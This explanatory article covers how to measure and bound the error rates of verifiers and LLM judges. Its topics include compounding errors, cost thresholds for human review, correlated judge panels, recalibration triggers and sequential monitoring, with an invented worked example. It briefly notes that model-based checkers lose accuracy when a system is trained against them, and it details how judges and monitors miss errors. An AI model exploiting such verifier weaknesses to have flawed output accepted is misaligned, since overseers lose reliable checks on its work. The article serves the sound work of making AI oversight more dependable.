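Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while model-based ones can become less accurate once developers train a system against them. An error bound measured on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't cover a training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

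### Errors across a long answer

Suppose 10% of the claims in a report are false and the verifier accepts 20% of false claims. Then 2% of all claims are undetected errors. If a report has 20 claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one undetected error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The table gives this chance for other lengths and rates.

| Undetected errors per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
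|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

For a 20-claim report to have less than a 5% chance of containing an undetected error, the undetected error rate must be at most 0.26% per claim. A stricter verifier threshold can help, but false rejections also accumulate across claims.

Errors in the same report are rarely independent. Its claims may share an outdated source or a difficult subject, and Godbole and Jia found that a verifier's errors depend on which model wrote the text. If each claim has a 2% chance of containing an undetected error, reports of 20 claims average 0.4 errors each, however the errors are distributed. The chance that a report contains at least one error is only 2% if the errors always occur together, so that a few reports are wrong throughout. It rises to 40% if no report contains more than one.

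When errors share a cause, the share of reports with at least one undetected error usually falls below 33%. For example, suppose one report in ten relies on an outdated source and has undetected errors in 11% of its claims, while the others have them in 1%. The average error rate per claim is still 2%, but only 25% of reports contain an undetected error. The risk is 90% for reports that use the outdated source and 18% for the rest. If the system can tell which source a report used, the envelope should describe the two groups separately.

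In a chain of reasoning, one error can also make later steps wrong. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of introducing a new undetected error, and every step after an error is wrong as well. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is again 33%, but on average 19% of the steps are wrong. Putting that 19% into the formula for independent errors would give a 98% chance of a wrong conclusion. The correct input is the rate of new errors, which a team can measure by checking each step with all the earlier steps correct.

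Errors can also grow when the verifier guides the writing instead of checking the finished text. If it scores partial answers and the system continues only the highest-scoring one, an early wrong score determines which steps the model can write later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2026) starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in such a verifier can build up during generation until standard methods fail badly. Measuring error rates on finished answers would not detect this buildup.

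By labelling whole reports, a team can bound the share of flawed reports without assuming that errors are independent. If 59 random reports contain no undetected errors, the Clopper–Pearson calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of reports are flawed. At 20 claims per report, reaching the same bound through the rate per claim takes 1,169 error-free claims and requires the errors to be independent. The 59 reports contain 1,180 claims, so labelling whole reports takes almost no extra work.

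## Using an envelope to decide which verdicts to act on

A system should act on a verdict when the likely cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of checking. If *r* is the envelope's upper bound on the error rate, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and *h* the cost of a human check, the system acts when

$$r\,C<h$$

If an error costs 100 and a check costs 3, skipping the check is worthwhile only when the bound on the error rate is under 3%. The invented support assistant described at the start had a bound of 4%, so at these costs a person would have to check everything its verifier accepted. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with working out this trade-off between errors and abstentions.

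Acceptances and rejections need separate bounds because their errors have different costs. If wrongly rejecting a good claim costs just 5, a rejection is worth checking only when the bound on wrong rejections is above 60%.

Reviewers miss some wrong verdicts, so a check prevents less harm. If they miss a share *m* of them, the limit on *r* becomes *h*/((1 − *m*)*C*). If they miss 20%, the limit rises from 3% to 3.75%.

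Using the upper bound instead of the best estimate is cautious but adds cost. Suppose the estimated error rate is 2% but the bound is 4%. Acting would cost about 2 per verdict, but the rule requires a check that costs 3. At 10,000 verdicts a week, the difference would pay for over 3,000 more labels, which would tighten the bound.

### Choices outside the envelope

Nobody has measured the error rate outside the envelope, so the system can't apply the rule to the verdict itself, but it can still compare the alternatives. The losses below are invented, and an error again counts as a loss of 100.

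| Choice | Assumptions | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | A search costs 0.2 and brings 60% of claims inside an envelope with a 2% bound; a person checks the rest | 2.6 |
| Pass to a stronger verifier | A call costs 0.5, and its own envelope covers these claims with a 2% bound | 2.5 |
| Ask a person | A check costs 3 and finds every error | 3.0 |
| Refuse to answer | The user has to contact support, which costs 5 | 5.0 |

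A stronger verifier is a good choice only if someone has measured its error rate on the cases passed to it. Those cases are harder than average, so its error rate on ordinary cases is too low an estimate.

Withholding a doubtful output can do the least harm when the output is optional. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese report on a Netflix engineering post, describes a judge that checks one-sentence reasons for recommending a film or series. Netflix discards doubtful sentences by default, and the viewer isn't shown a reason.

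Tan describes a structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar in which the calculated stresses were low enough to pass, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had converged. The workflow therefore referred the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them. Tan also cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, so reviewers are probably a better check if they judge the case before seeing the verifier's reasoning.

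### From tolerated harm to a required error rate

The cost rule uses averages, which suits frequent, moderate losses. For rarer, more serious harm, safety engineers start with how often the whole system is allowed to cause it, then divide that allowance among the components.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) sets a limit on missed signs for the image detector in an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure, one that slightly reduces safety margins, about once in 1,000 flight hours. The detector's share of this allowance is 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

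The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six. It misses the sign if it fails on seven or more. If *p* is the chance of failing on one image, and failures are independent, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}\le 0.0002$$

This holds for *p* up to about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. A detector that fails on one image in ten could therefore be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

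But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the detector fails independently on each image. If fog made the detector fail on all 12 images together, a 10% failure rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and uses the assumption only to set the requirement. Tests must use realistic image sequences to show that the system meets it. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the original allowance would take 14,978 taxi operations without a missed sign. Pai calculates that estimating the failure rate per image closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent images, but calls the formula pessimistic.

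The same reasoning gives a requirement for a document checker. Suppose a company tolerates 2 undetected unsupported claims per 1,000 claims that its assistant writes, and 10% of the claims are unsupported. The verifier's false acceptance rate must then be at most 2%. If a new assistant writes twice as many unsupported claims, the limit drops to 1%.

### Contracts between components

A component's error rate usually depends on the inputs it receives from other components. An assume-guarantee contract specifies an assumption about those inputs and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability when the assumption is met. Each component's guarantee must then satisfy the next component's assumption.

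Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such layers for agents. One checks a plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules, another checks that current conditions are within the operational design domain, and the last controls execution. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

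$$\Pr(\text{all three hold})\ \ge\ p_1+p_2+p_3-2$$

If each of three layers is safe 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time, regardless of how the failures are related. Similarly, if at most 1% of the claims a document checker accepts come with an outdated manual and at most 4% lack support in the manual supplied, then at most 5% have one or both problems.

Correlated failures do no harm in this calculation, because two failures on the same case spoil only one case. They matter a great deal when one component backs up another. If two verifiers each accept 10% of bad outputs, they would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always made the same mistakes.

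A contract in this form provides no guarantee once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation, which requires a measure of how far an input is from the assumed inputs. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure for the meaning of language.

### Deterministic and statistical checkers

A deterministic checker applies a fixed rule, such as requiring every number in a claim to occur in the cited passage. The checker is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks its rule. As Tan points out, this guarantee doesn't depend on how the output was produced, so it still holds under a new generator, a new prompt or a deliberate attack. A statistical guarantee covers only a fixed configuration and inputs like those in the calibration set.

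A sound checker can still accept an output that satisfies its rule but not the purpose of the rule. The number checker would accept "the battery lasts 12 hours" when the passage gives 12 hours as the charging time. In Tan's wing-spar study, an AI-generated program for the part's geometry passed all 23 deterministic checks on the first attempt. This is good evidence that the geometry met those 23 conditions, but not that the conditions covered everything the engineers needed.

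A system can use a deterministic checker to confirm that the passage comes from the current manual and a statistical one to check whether the passage supports the claim.

### The ground truth behind a verdict

Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that the source of a verifier's ground truth limits what its verdicts can guarantee, however good the verifier is. Yin ranks verifiers by this source, starting with a model's own statement that it has checked its work, then rules taken from the problem text, then independent reference answers, and finally formal proof systems.

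Checking each proposed answer cannot show that the list of answers is complete. Substituting *x* = 2 into *x*² = 4 proves that 2 is a solution but does not reveal that −2 is missing. Similarly, a document checker can accept every sentence of a summary that leaves out a safety warning.

Yin also argues that another language model's answer is not independent ground truth, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of over 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, and highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across developers. But independence is a matter of degree, and human labels also contain errors. A team can measure how often model-written labels are wrong by having people check a random sample.

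A trustworthy verdict requires good ground truth, but the envelope still needs measured error rates because verifiers also make errors of judgement. Yin traces every verification failure in four case studies to the ground truth rather than the verifier's judgement, but this does not hold in general. In *LongNovel*, for example, judges that had the full text still missed many faulty summaries.

### Panels of judges

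Taking a majority vote among several judges can be a simple way to lower the error rate. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this in a July 2026 audit by sampling the same judge repeatedly. The audit measured the correlation ρ between errors, which is 0 when the votes err independently and 1 when they are always either all correct or all incorrect.

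On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. To predict a panel's accuracy, Yang and colleagues let the judge's chance of being right vary from case to case:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

If the accuracy of a single vote, *p*, is 0.8 and ρ is 0.7, a majority of five is right 80.7% of the time, so the four extra votes add less than one percentage point to accuracy. This model's predictions for LLMBar had a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed the votes were independent.

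One of the audit's examples is less convincing. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but correlation between the votes didn't prevent a larger gain. This judge was wrong more often than right, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy.

Majority voting has the same problem when judges share a bias towards accepting. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but rejected under 25% of wrong ones. If these rates were exactly 96% and 25% and the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of 14 judges would reject only about 1% of wrong outputs. Rejecting any output that at least four judges reject would catch about 48% of wrong outputs and wrongly reject about 0.2% of correct ones.

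In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET reports that this four-judge veto cut the largest error in its estimates of models' quality to 2.8%. Correcting the estimates with human labels for five models' outputs reduced it to 1.2% and took about 200 hours of annotation. Both figures are errors in a model's overall score, so they do not bound the error rate of individual verdicts.

The opposite voting rule, which flags an output only when every repeated run of a judge fails it, makes sense when false alarms are the main problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor an AI service for schools. Only 0.6% of their flags were real failures, so analysts had to read about 170 to find one. The team adopted this voting rule, softened the rubrics, and chose a judge model for each task. Precision rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set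 of severe failures, though that set can't show how many milder failures they missed after the changes.

Using different models as judges helps somewhat. Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 coding-agent trajectories and found that averaging different models' scores worked better than resampling one model. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also performed worse than they would if the judges' errors were independent. Treating the panel as a single verifier and measuring its error rates on labelled cases is safer, because it requires no assumption about how the judges' errors are related.

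### Replacing the verifier

A score can change when a team replaces the judge, even if the outputs stay the same. Yang and colleagues compared judges on four datasets to see whether newer or larger models were reliably better.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
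| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger Qwen3 model was clearly better on LLMBar, but its lower scores on the last two datasets could be due to chance. Across both model families, Yang and colleagues compared a model with the next size or release 18 times. After correction for multiple tests, only two of the differences were significant, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B.

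The old envelope may not apply to a new judge, even if the two judges' accuracy doesn't differ significantly. Two judges can be equally accurate but wrong about different cases, as Godbole and Jia found with document checkers. Judges also differ in severity. Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so a threshold chosen for one could trigger far too many or too few alerts with another.

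The surrounding software can change the results too. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, which appeared to raise Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by up to 31.7 points. But when the software couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. It didn't save the replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. An envelope should state how the software handles unreadable verdicts.

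Replacing a verifier doesn't always require new labels. If people labelled a random sample of outputs, the new verifier can be tested on the same sample, provided the sample still resembles current outputs and nobody used it to tune the new verifier. Labelling only the claims that the old verifier accepted is not enough, because the new one will accept some that the old one rejected.

### When to recalibrate

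A small change to a prompt can affect a judge's verdicts as much as a new model can. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first giving them the rule alone and then within a longer set. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when the same rule appeared in a full policy document. The judges were almost always more lenient with the longer set, and their inconsistency grew with its length. Adding an unrelated rule can therefore raise the false acceptance rate for existing rules.

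A team should recalibrate after any of these events:

- The verifier's model, prompt, rules, reasoning budget or output parser changes.
- A new model writes the outputs, or training changes the existing one.
- The documents or the retrieval method change.
- The team changes what counts as a correct verdict.
- The base rate or the mix of inputs leaves the stated range.
- Monitoring detects too many errors, or the envelope reaches its expiry date.

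Some problems are easy to find before labelling starts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool from the research organisation RAND for stress-testing judges. Google guidance from October 2026, reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), recommends scoring the same output several times, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing judges with human experts using agreement measures that correct for chance.

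The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero, even when most outputs are good. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement. Even with kappa, an envelope still needs both acceptance rates.

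Google's third recommendation is to use several judges and watch for disagreement between them as a way to detect deterioration without immediate human review. This method misses errors that the judges share.

### Monitoring a deployed verifier

Random samples with human labels can reveal those shared errors. During its trials, Netflix's system judged hundreds of thousands of sentences a week, and FORSMILE reports that people rescore about 300 a week. If the judge's verdicts drift from the human scores, the team retunes the judge, and a person approves any change to the rubric. If 12 of 300 verdicts are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 6%. A sample of this size would usually reveal a rise from 4% to 10% within a week, but not a rise from 4% to 5%.

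Repeating an ordinary test every week produces false alarms. With a 5% chance of one each week, the chance of at least one in a year is up to 93%. Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Bensalem and colleagues recommend such methods because they stay valid as data keeps coming in. They also note that these methods give wider intervals and that nobody has yet extended them to systems with several layers.

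A simple sequential test for a 3% limit on the error rate keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each wrong verdict in the labelled sample doubles the score, and each right one multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97. The factor is the probability of that result at a 6% error rate divided by its probability at a 3% error rate. If the true error rate stays at or below 3%, the expected score never rises, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

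If the error rate is 9% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 100 labels on average, and at 6%, after about 275. A long period of good performance slows the test down because the score becomes very small. After 500 labels at an error rate of 1.2%, detecting a jump to 9% takes over 400 more labels. Restarting the test every few months solves this, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

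### A worked envelope

The envelope below is invented. It describes a stricter version of the support assistant's verifier, where an error costs 100 and a human check costs 3.

| Entry | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version 4, prompt 15, fixed threshold; an unreadable verdict counts as a rejection |
| Inputs | English claims of up to 40 words, each with a passage of up to 2,000 words; a program confirms that the passage is from the current manual |
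| Source of claims | Assistant version 7 |
| Base rate | 85% to 95% of claims supported |
| Labels | 5,000 random claims, one per conversation; two product experts judged each from the passage alone |
| True acceptance rate | 4,140 of 4,500 (92.0%); at least 91.2% |
| False acceptance rate | 50 of 500 (10.0%); at most 13.0% |
| Error bound | At most 2.5% of accepted claims unsupported, with 95% confidence |
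| Rejected claims and inputs outside the envelope | A person checks them |
| Monitoring | Experts label 100 random accepted claims a week for a sequential test with a 3% limit |
| Expiry | After six months, an alarm or any change to the entries above |

The error bound combines the least favourable values in the table, which are a true acceptance rate of 91.2%, a false acceptance rate of 13.0% and a base rate of 85%:

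$$\frac{0.130\times0.15}{0.912\times0.85+0.130\times0.15}\approx 2.5\%$$

The bound is below 3%, so the system can act on acceptances. If only 80% of claims were supported, the bound would be 3.4% and a person would have to check every accepted claim. The acceptance rate gives early warning of such a drop without labels, since it should fall from about 84% to 80% as the share of supported claims falls from 90% to 85%.

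At a base rate of 90%, every 100 claims lead to about 16 human checks and one undetected error, at a total cost of about 149. Checking all 100 would cost 300, and accepting all 100 without checks would cost 1,000. If each label costs 3, the savings cover the cost of the calibration set after about 10,000 claims.

If some labels are wrong, the true error rate could exceed the bound. Suppose the team rechecks every disagreement between the verifier and the labels, plus 299 random agreements, and finds no mistakes among the agreements. The verifier and the label could still both be wrong on up to 1% of all 4,590 agreements, or 46 claims. If these were all unsupported claims that the verifier had accepted, the error rate at a base rate of 85% would be about 3.3%. Rechecking 1,500 agreements without finding a mistake would reduce the 46 possible shared mistakes to nine and give a bound of about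 2.8%. The confidence in that bound would be 90%, because the two 5% risks add up.

Published verifiers usually come with a model name, a list of test sets and an average score. They seldom come with a range of base rates, an upper limit on the error rate, the error rate of the labels, a rule for inputs outside the tested range, or an expiry condition. Many papers also leave out the separate acceptance rates. Yang and colleagues ask judge studies to report how many verdicts the program could read, what it did with the others, how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, and how strongly panel members' errors were correlated.
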